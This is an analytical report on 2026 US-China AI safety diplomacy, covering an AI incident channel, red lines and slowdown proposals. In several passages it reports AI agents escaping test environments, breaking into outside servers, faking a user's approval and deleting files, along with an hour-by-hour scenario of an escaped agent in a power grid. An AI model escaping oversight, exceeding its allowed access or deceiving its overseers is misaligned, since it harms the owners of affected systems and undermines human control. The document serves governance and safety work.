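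Knight and Singer cite a precedent from biology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, and scientists worldwide protested. China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee, bringing many of its rules into line with Western ones, "at least on paper". This shows that outside pressure and shared standards can influence Chinese rules without a treaty. But China probably gave up little by imposing the ban, whereas strict limits on frontier models could set it back in a contest it considers vital.

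Kimmel also asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for official talks on their value and their chance of progress. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked in Track II dialogues on AI safety. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts. Still, the doubts of people who have negotiated with China are a reason to keep the talks modest, and they suggest that even modest talks may fail.

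### Whether China would gain more

Another objection is that the United States would be helping a competitor. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains how safety techniques can also make AI more capable. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be used to train that ability into it. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers short of advanced chips. Safer AI is also easier to put into weapons. RAND adds that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up.

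The United States faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It refused to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

Sheehan would weigh a technique's gain in safety against its gain in capability. If it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure the two effects that precisely in advance. RAND recommends the simpler precaution of concentrating on non-technical subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. China already had experience with incident reporting, since all three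 of its AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

The United States would also benefit from safer Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. Knight and Singer cite US government research on a DeepSeek model released in 2025. Common methods of bypassing its safeguards produced harmful answers 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. Newer Chinese models may be better protected, but any that are not could be misused against Americans too.

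Some former US officials support talks because of what the United States could learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going". There may be more to learn as Chinese models catch up with American ones. China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

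Chu also argued that without talks the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. They could also use the talks to look for American weaknesses.

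## The case for crisis management first, and how an AI incident channel would work

Some experts think the two governments should prepare for an AI accident before they do anything else. They worry that one country will mistake a malfunction of the other's AI system, or a criminal's misuse of it, for a deliberate attack. Sharing test methods can make accidents rarer, but only slowly, and an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks by itself) could escape from a laboratory at any time. These experts want named contacts, agreed procedures and incident notification, which is a commitment to tell the other side promptly about a serious AI accident, misuse or malfunction. The channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 could provide all three, but its working rules are still unknown.

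### How a malfunction could look like an attack

A government that finds an intruder in its power grid has to work out who sent it and why. Technical traces may lead to computers in another country, but they rarely reveal anyone's intentions. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) lists a false warning, a misclassification and an unintended cyber operation as failures that the other side could easily interpret as hostile. Governments that distrust each other may lack the time and information to recognise an accident, and so may retaliate.

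Automated defences make crises harder to manage. In a scenario from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one country's defensive AI automatically responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and strikes back before anyone understands what happened. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, describes a military drone that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US armed forces would then want to tell their Chinese counterparts quickly that nobody had ordered the drone's actions.

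An AI error has already nearly caused a confrontation. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report falsely suggested that it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot's inaccurate answer, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Aircraft were in the air when officials rechecked the report and stopped the operation.

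CNN broke the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) cites this timing to suggest that the near miss led to the incident channel, but neither government has connected the two. A channel would not have prevented this mistake, because the Americans did not realize they were making it. It might have helped them explain the boarding afterwards.

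### Who wants crisis tools, and how much they want

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and honorary fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, proposes the most ambitious plan. He accepts that the dialogue will not produce arms control but thinks it could set up a "crisis management mechanism". The governments would also use it to define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biological security, autonomous military escalation, stolen models and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who want only an exchange of safety practices, reply that this is more than the next phase of talks can deliver.

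They too would let specialists contact each other when something urgent happens, so their disagreement is mostly about the red lines. Triolo's combination makes some sense, because an emergency message is easier to interpret if both sides have already said which acts they consider intolerable. But negotiating five sets of red lines could take years, and the two countries could set up a telephone line without waiting for those talks to finish.

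Xiao proposes starting smaller, with agencies in each country designating emergency contact points for AI that could later grow into a fuller crisis system. The contacts could handle major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious AI-enabled cyber events, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and warnings about weaknesses in AI systems. In May she also suggested joint or parallel exercises for officials to work through imagined AI emergencies, according to AI Safety in China. However, she considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, ahead of crisis tools.

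Warnings about weaknesses, her last category, could be useful but could easily become accusations. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. A private warning between engineers might have led to a repair with less publicity, but only if the Americans had believed it.

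The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, calls for the two capitals to develop "a habit of talking" before they need it (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). It has also adapted intelligence agencies' methods for spotting early signs of an attack to help officials spot early signs of loss of control over AI. Its staff presented this work in Shanghai and Beijing, according to the institute's *Ahead of Beijing*. Agreed warning signs would help officials decide when to contact the other capital about an odd event.

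Interest extends beyond the two countries. In December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, called for AI crisis hotlines with China (Lin 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

### The Track II proposals of September 2026

Shortly before the September talks, two members of the Track II dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University published proposals for preventing an AI crisis between the two armed forces. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote the American half of Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), and Jiang wrote the Chinese half. A Reuters report, carried as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), describes six measures:

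- Only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's strategically important infrastructure or its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. This is Sisson's proposal, and the other five are Jiang's.
- AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons.
- AI should never attack nuclear command systems autonomously.
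- Critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare, should have protection.
- The two countries should agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.
- The two armed forces should have a dedicated hotline for AI incidents.

The hotline is the only measure meant for use during a crisis, while the others would make a crisis less likely or easier to interpret. If both countries kept humans in charge of attacks on nuclear command systems, a government that found an AI agent inside such a system would have some reason to suspect a malfunction. But it could also conclude that a person must have ordered the attack. The rule therefore works best alongside a hotline that lets the other side explain itself.

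Jiang's hotline would let a government say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, because a government often won't know the cause in the first hours, and a wrong explanation would damage its credibility. Neither government has publicly endorsed any of the six proposals.

### What is known about the channel

By early December the governments had settled little beyond the channel's existence.

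| Question | What the governments have said | What remains undecided or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| What is an incident? | "AI incidents", or "SI incidents" in the American text | Any definition |
| How serious must it be? | Washington proposed covering threats to national security; Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents | Whether China accepts this threshold, and who decides that an event meets it |
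| Who sends and receives alerts? | Either government may alert the other | The agencies and their staff |
| How fast? | Promptly, according to Bessent | Any deadline |
| What does an alert contain? | Nothing | Everything |
| How does the receiver know it is genuine? | Nothing | Everything |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Any duty to reply, help or investigate |

Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification, which is normal for a confidence-building measure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A channel between two governments that imposes no rules on companies meets that condition.

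*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) contains the most detailed design. Elmgren and Koh work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, and published their provisional recommendations before the governments agreed on the channel. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. That excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. They would also handle clearly hostile acts by a government through other channels.

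A threshold is necessary because small incidents are common. According to Wang, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by 9 August 2026, including 306 in July. Most did little damage, as when an agent faked a user's approval or deleted files. If every case led to an alert, officials would soon stop reading the alerts.

Wang also asks who would decide that an event threatens national security. If one government wrote the definition alone, he argues, it could use the channel to demand answers from the other whenever it liked. The United States could, for instance, demand an explanation for every suspicious act by a Chinese model and treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. In practice, China's insistence on reciprocity therefore means that both governments should write the definition and both should have to report.

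Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The State Department already runs the American end of a communications centre for nuclear risks. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Each end would then have both diplomats and people who understand the technology.

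The pairing addresses a problem that Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the ability to evaluate models and the power to act often belong to different agencies. CAISI, for example, can only make recommendations, and in April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days. The Treasury has led the talks, but it has few AI staff and has not traditionally dealt with the subject. An alert will not reduce tensions if the official who receives it cannot understand it or act on it.

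Jiang wants a military channel, while Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. The two countries may need both. Foreign ministries could handle an accident at a company, but a malfunctioning drone near a warship requires commanders to talk to each other. The two militaries' planned memorandum on crisis communication could cover such cases if its text mentions AI.

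Another gap is that the plan has no role for private companies, as Lim and Kok (2026) note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The developer will usually know first that its agent has escaped, and the channel is useless until the developer tells its government. Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives in a standing dialogue that also agreed on definitions, shared routine information, set notification procedures and reviewed incidents afterwards. Lim and Kok also report that Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considers such a channel within easy reach but questions whether the governments will use it well.

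Elmgren and Koh would restrict messages to technical facts and leave out blame, intelligence and arguments about policy. The first alert could give the time, the kind of system, the networks it had reached, whether anyone had stopped it, and whom to call. It should probably not explain how the system got in, because the receiving government could use that information to attack someone else before the software's owners fixed the weakness.

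Authentication matters more now that AI makes officials' voices easy to imitate, but neither government has discussed it in public. A criminal who forged an alert could cause the kind of crisis the channel is meant to prevent. The usual precautions, which confirm who sent a message but not whether it is true, are a dedicated encrypted line, codes exchanged in advance, and a return call to a number already on file.

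### An escaped agent, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in a closed environment. The agent gets out and enters the network of a power company in a Chinese province. With a working channel, the first day might go as follows.

- Hour 0: The agent enters the power company's network, and nobody in either country notices.
- Hour 3: The power company finds an intruder and traces it to computers in the United States. Chinese officials cannot tell whether a company, a criminal or the US military is responsible.
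- Hour 5: Engineers at the American company discover that the agent has left the test environment. They shut it down but don't yet know what it has touched.
- Hour 7: The company's records show an address belonging to the Chinese power company. The company calls CAISI, which alerts the State Department.
- Hour 9: The State Department sends a first notice. It says that an AI system under test at a private company entered a Chinese network, that the company stopped it at hour 5, and that no part of the US government ordered the intrusion.
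- Hour 10: A duty officer in Beijing checks that the notice is genuine, confirms receipt, and passes it to technical staff and senior officials.
- Hour 12: Chinese specialists compare the times in the notice with the power company's records and find that the intruder's activity did stop at hour 5.
- Hour 24: The United States sends a fuller account of what the agent did and whether it left anything behind. A joint review follows some weeks later.

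The most dangerous period is between hours 3 and 9, when China knows about the intrusion but has no explanation. A channel that each side uses only to report its own incidents does little during those hours. If China could also use it to ask whether the intruder was American, the State Department could begin calling companies at hour 4, and the company might find its missing agent sooner. A rule that both sides answer such questions within an hour or two, even if only to say that they are looking, would help more than a detailed report the next day.

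The existing defence line is much slower. According to Elmgren and Koh, a call on it requires 48 hours' notice. If one side requested a call at hour 9, the two sides would talk at about hour 57, more than two days after the power company found the intruder.

Even after a prompt notice, Chinese specialists could confirm when the intrusion stopped, but no technical check could show them that it began as an accident. An intelligence agency could invent a story about a laboratory test to cover up a failed operation. The United States would have a reason not to lie, since China would disbelieve every later notice if it found out, but Chinese officials might still assume the intrusion was deliberate.

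The reverse case is harder. If a Chinese company's agent entered an American power network, someone in Beijing would have to admit a Chinese mistake to the United States within hours. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials do not want to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take "days if not longer". The leaders could shorten this delay by approving a standard first notice in advance, so that a duty officer could fill in the facts and send it without asking permission.

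### Whether the 2026 escapes would have qualified

The example goes only slightly beyond events that developers disclosed in 2026. Between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents under test got out onto the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Wang reports that they obtained private data. Xiao adds that a freely available model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain them, so Chinese technology was useful in an American emergency without any contact between the governments.

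In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had left test environments and broken into outside systems, Reuters reported in a December article on European plans to investigate both companies.

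Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, the Australian case would almost certainly not have qualified, because it endangered nobody and required no large-scale response. The Hugging Face case comes closer to qualifying because hundreds of agents acted outside human control for several days, but the known harm was to one company's data. Washington's proposed national security threshold could cover the Hugging Face case, depending on how officials interpret the threshold. Both cases would fall under Xiao's broader category of unexpected behaviour by a frontier model.

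Neither of the two OpenAI cases seems to have involved a Chinese network, so the United States would have had little to explain to Beijing. But if the model had entered a Chinese government statistics service, officials there would have found an American system inside a state network. They might well have suspected espionage, even though no patient's records had leaked. A threshold based only on damage would have let the US government stay silent about the kind of event the channel is meant to explain.

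A better test would be whether the other side could reasonably mistake the event for an attack. That would cover any uncontrolled entry into the other country's government, military or infrastructure networks, however slight the damage, and exclude most of the 1,664 cases in the British count. Serious events elsewhere, such as the Hugging Face case, could form a separate category, which the two sides might discuss at a regular meeting rather than through urgent alerts.

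Almost any reporting threshold would leave out government operations. Just Security, an American law and policy publication, calls the laboratory escapes "warning shots" and warns that an agent sent by a government to attack real targets could do far more damage if it went out of control. It might even cause a military confrontation. To report such an accident, a government would have to admit to a secret operation against the other side or a third country. The channel is therefore likely to work best for accidents at companies, and governments may be least willing to report the most dangerous accidents.

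### What earlier agreements achieved

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. Each government therefore had to report unexplained events it detected as well as its own mistakes. An AI channel that carried questions would follow the same principle.

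When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, they already had a direct line for written messages, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Written messages avoid some translation mistakes and can arrive when nobody senior is ready to talk. Nobody can show that the 1971 agreement prevented a war, but it defined what to report and specified the direct line for urgent messages. The AI channel has no such definitions yet. Christopher LaRoche also identified this gap in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes.

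Countries adopted the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident because the Soviet government had taken two days to acknowledge the Chernobyl accident. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had already detected the radiation. The convention requires a country to give immediate notice of an accident that could send dangerous radioactive material across a border, including its time, place and nature, and to provide more details as they become available. Each country also names a contact point that is always open.

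The United States and China have both joined the convention, so China has already accepted a legal duty to report some of its own technical accidents. But a nuclear accident is hard to hide, because neighbouring countries can measure the radiation. An AI agent may leave few traces, and investigators may never learn which country it came from, so a government whose laboratory caused an AI accident would be more tempted to say nothing.

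American experience with China is less encouraging. In 1998 the two countries signed a maritime agreement under which their armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. Elmgren and Koh report that China did not answer American calls on the hotline between the two capitals after the collision, or after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

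This happened again with later lines. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the US Navy, in Fortune (2023). The two sides spoke about 24 hours later. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

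Godek and Elmgren nonetheless take the maritime agreement as a model for their standing dialogue. The record partly supports that choice. The meetings let officers get to know each other and discuss past incidents, but they did not get anyone in Beijing to answer the telephone in 2001.

### Silence as leverage

Critics can argue from these cases that Beijing stays silent on purpose. If American commanders know that China will always answer, they can send ships and aircraft close to its coast at less risk. Uncertainty makes them more careful. Refusing to talk also punishes Washington and lets China demand something in return for resuming contact. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that China has sought concessions for joining earlier mechanisms. China cancelled several sets of military talks when Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Elmgren and Koh interpret this as a signal of displeasure that also left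 the defence line effectively unusable.

Freeman instead thinks junior Chinese officers lack the authority to speak to Americans before their leaders have decided on a position. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, and both may be. The cancellations of 2022 were a public punishment, which fits the leverage argument. The delay of about a day in 2009 looks more like officials waiting for instructions. The difference matters for the channel because advance approval of routine messages could prevent that kind of delay but would not change a deliberate policy of silence.

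Supporters of the channel reply that China would have less to gain from silence in an AI emergency. When the Americans wanted to talk in 1999, 2001 and 2009, both sides already knew who was involved, so China could refuse to answer without raising doubts about that. If a Chinese company's AI agent were loose in an American power grid, silence could lead Washington to blame the Chinese government and retaliate, so China would have its own reason to speak. The argument is weaker when China is the victim, because its leaders might be angry enough about an intrusion to refuse to hear an explanation, as they did after the Belgrade bombing.

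Some evidence suggests that Beijing takes AI emergencies seriously for its own reasons. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh. They think a shared fear of such incidents best protects against bargaining, because neither side would be doing the other a favour by joining an incident channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly told Lim and Kok that the channel can work without strategic trust as long as both countries recognise that they are vulnerable.

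Elmgren and Koh also propose that staff at both ends exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that using the line does not require a political decision each time. These exchanges would give an early indication of which explanation of Beijing's silence is right. If the Chinese staff kept answering test messages during the next dispute over Taiwan, the Americans would have some reason to expect an answer in an emergency. If the replies stopped, Washington would at least know before an accident that it needed another way to reach Beijing.

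## The case for joint red lines and negotiated limits on AI models

An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and a shared test changes little if companies are still allowed to release models that fail it. Some experts therefore want the United States and China to agree on what AI systems must not do or be built to do. The more cautious of them want only a few red lines. Others want the two governments to slow the development of frontier models or halt part of it. Any such deal would need verification, which parallel action would not.

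### The red lines scientists drafted in Beijing

The most detailed joint proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track II meetings between scientists and governance experts from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. The second, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes five red lines.

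| Red line | What the statement rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself, or create another at least as able, without explicit human approval and assistance | Whether approving a long automated project covers every step in it |
| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence | What counts as undue |
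| Assisting weapon development | Substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or a breach of the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much uplift is substantial |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can by itself carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

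Autonomous replication means an AI system copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running without human help. The other four items depend on the one on deception, because a regulator cannot enforce any of them if a model hides its abilities during a test.

Three of the items (replication, cyberattacks and deception) cover what a system can do, even if it never does it. A company could not comply by adding a filter that refuses dangerous requests, since the ability would remain. On that reading, developers may already have crossed the line on cyberattacks. The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 did so without human direction, although the known harm was probably too small to count as serious. The item on power seeking is looser and covers only what a system does.

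The scientists also described how governments should enforce the lines. Each country would register AI models and training runs above a set level of computing power or capability. Developers would bear the burden of proving that their systems would not cross a line. An international audit would judge each country's rules, and a country whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. The audit would be the hardest step for Washington and Beijing to accept, because outsiders would be judging their laws.

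The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from an American frontier developer signed. According to IDAIS, which organised the meeting, senior Chinese officials who met the scientists on the second day "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. Neither government has adopted the list.

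### What the Venice and Shanghai statements changed

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, kept the Beijing list and focused on enforcing it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) introduced early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability suggesting that a model is close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. The scientists wanted more than tests because a test gives only a rough picture of a model. Governments could forbid further training until independent experts had approved the safety case.

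The Venice statement also set a longer-term goal of an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. Such a regime would go beyond red lines on particular abilities, because it could stop a whole class of models.

The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 shifted the emphasis again, this time to existing systems. Its statement says that some of them already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had mostly described future risks. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.) The Shanghai statement also calls for verifiable red lines on behaviour, meaning actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and checks.

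Red lines on behaviour are easier to accept than the Beijing wording, because a company can keep a capable model if its safeguards work. They are also riskier, since an inspector may not discover that a safeguard has failed until the model does something forbidden.

By 2025 the signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that evaluates AI models. IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026. Scientists also met in Singapore in May 2026, but the resulting text, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), aims to increase investment in safety research, which governments can support without limiting anyone.

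### The Global Call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several Tsinghua professors. More than 90 organisations have also signed, including Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

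The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include bans on uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance, and bans on behaviour by AI systems, such as replicating without authorisation. A list for the United States and China alone would probably have to be shorter. For example, China, which the Center for American Progress calls the top exporter of surveillance equipment, is unlikely to negotiate with the United States over surveillance.

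The organisers report that the same six subjects came up independently at all their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But agreeing on rules is much harder than agreeing on subjects. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records that the specific red lines discussed at one of these meetings, which brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, had notable support but not full consensus.

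As of December 2026, the United States and China have announced no red line that would bind an AI developer. Because the United States rejects global rules on AI, a UN agreement is unlikely soon, but a bilateral one may still be possible.

### Turning a red line into a rule

A red line can guide an engineer or an inspector only if it specifies a behaviour, a test, a threshold and a consequence. The red line on cyberattacks shows what each involves. The figures below are illustrative, and neither government has proposed them.

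A red line first has to define the behaviour it prohibits. The Beijing wording depends on "serious financial losses", which nobody can measure until after an attack. The Global Call's version is narrower and covers an AI agent that carries out every stage of an attack on well-defended critical infrastructure by itself, from finding a way in to causing the damage. A rule could narrow this further to attacks in which no human helps after the first instruction.

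For the test, engineers could build a closed copy of a power company's network, with its usual defences. They would give the model hacking tools and a single instruction, then record how far it got. They would also have to switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse, because anyone who stole it could do the same.

An attacker can run an agent hundreds of times, so even a 1 percent chance of success is dangerous. But a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has about an 82 percent chance of failing 20 attempts in a row (0.99²⁰). Testers would need about 300 straight failures to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. The two governments could set a lower, early-warning threshold, such as a model completing half the stages of an attack.

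An agreement could base the consequence of crossing a red line on OpenAI's safety policy. The company says that if one of its models reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability, it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Because a company can rewrite its own policy, the agreement would have to make this halt a legal duty in each country. It could also require each government to tell the other when a model crosses the line, and forbid the developer to release the model's parameters.

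Chinese engineers have done similar work. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and several other dangers. A companion report gives the results of testing 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators. The two countries could therefore start from existing thresholds, but they would have to reconcile different definitions, and each would need a way to check that the other had run its tests honestly.

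### McGuire's case for a wider American lead first

Chris McGuire thinks the United States should not try to negotiate limits yet. He led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on nuclear arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he argues that Beijing will not accept meaningful limits while it believes it can catch up. Even if it did, he says, nobody could verify the agreement and China would probably break it. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

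McGuire would open a narrow dialogue on safety while tightening export controls as far as possible. Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, smuggle others, rent them through cloud services abroad, or make their own with American equipment. He estimates that China is about eight months behind and thinks closing these gaps in the controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Chinese leaders might then fear American AI enough to accept limits on their own models in return for "even modest constraints" on American ones.

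The resulting agreement would probably bind China more than the United States, since McGuire expects China to have little leverage. According to Domino Theory, he also told Politico that a longer lead would let the United States write the regulations it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. He expects China to comply for fear that the United States would detect any cheating with its superior models and retaliate.

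The history McGuire cites fits this plan badly. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, then signed two agreements within nine months. A danger that frightened both sides produced those agreements, and he gives no example of a growing American lead doing the same. He also reports that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. They would see an offer from a country two years ahead the same way. McGuire answers that waiting for an AI version of the missile crisis means gambling on a disaster.

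Anthropic similarly argues that a US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would strengthen efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. If Chinese models caught up, it says, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate. That is plausible, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would hold back.

### Slowing the frontier

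A second group wants to limit the speed of AI development. On 28 July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support "an international effort" to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. More than 1,300 people eventually signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The request does not mention China or specify how pacing would work.

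Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. They think this would make a slowdown possible without futuristic monitoring technology. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the two governments to use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability, and to prepare ways of verifying them.

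In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

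The two parts of the plan make sense together from an American point of view, because the United States gives up less by slowing down if a rival can't use the time to catch up. To Beijing, they look like a proposal to slow the race while keeping China behind. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for AI legislation, but American legislation would not bind Chinese developers, even if it slowed American ones. Researchers at Fudan University had already looked for commercial as well as technical motives behind an earlier Anthropic call for a global pause.

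Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying the United States could not do it "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress saw a possible opening, since his objection might weaken if China offered to cooperate. It proposed that the two governments set up a working group on pacing and agree on a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down. It also wanted both governments to publish their research on alignment and on keeping models under control.

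Before the September talks, a post linked to China's state broadcaster set two conditions for discussing AI rules. The countries would have to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States would have to show, with outside audits, that any rules also bound its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has largely met the second condition. Washington has restricted the release of some American models but no Chinese open-weight ones, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. But a state law and secret federal rules may not convince Chinese officials.

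The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of AI training runs and restrict dangerous research, while leaving people free to use today's AI. The limit would be a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training, and inspectors would track AI chips to enforce it. A numerical limit is much clearer than a phrase like "unduly increase its power", but it is crude, because better training methods can produce the same dangerous ability with less computing.

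### Whether to trade chips for safety

China might want something in return for accepting limits, most obviously access to American chips. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China that loosening export controls to secure a safety agreement would be "a trade worth considering", though he would not give them up unilaterally.

Mallaby had supported the controls in 2023. He changed his mind partly because Chinese companies built powerful models anyway and, by his estimate, were only six months behind. He also spent eight days in China in 2026 and had about 30 conversations about AI, in which people raised safety unprompted. He admits this is a small and unrepresentative sample. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but speeding up.

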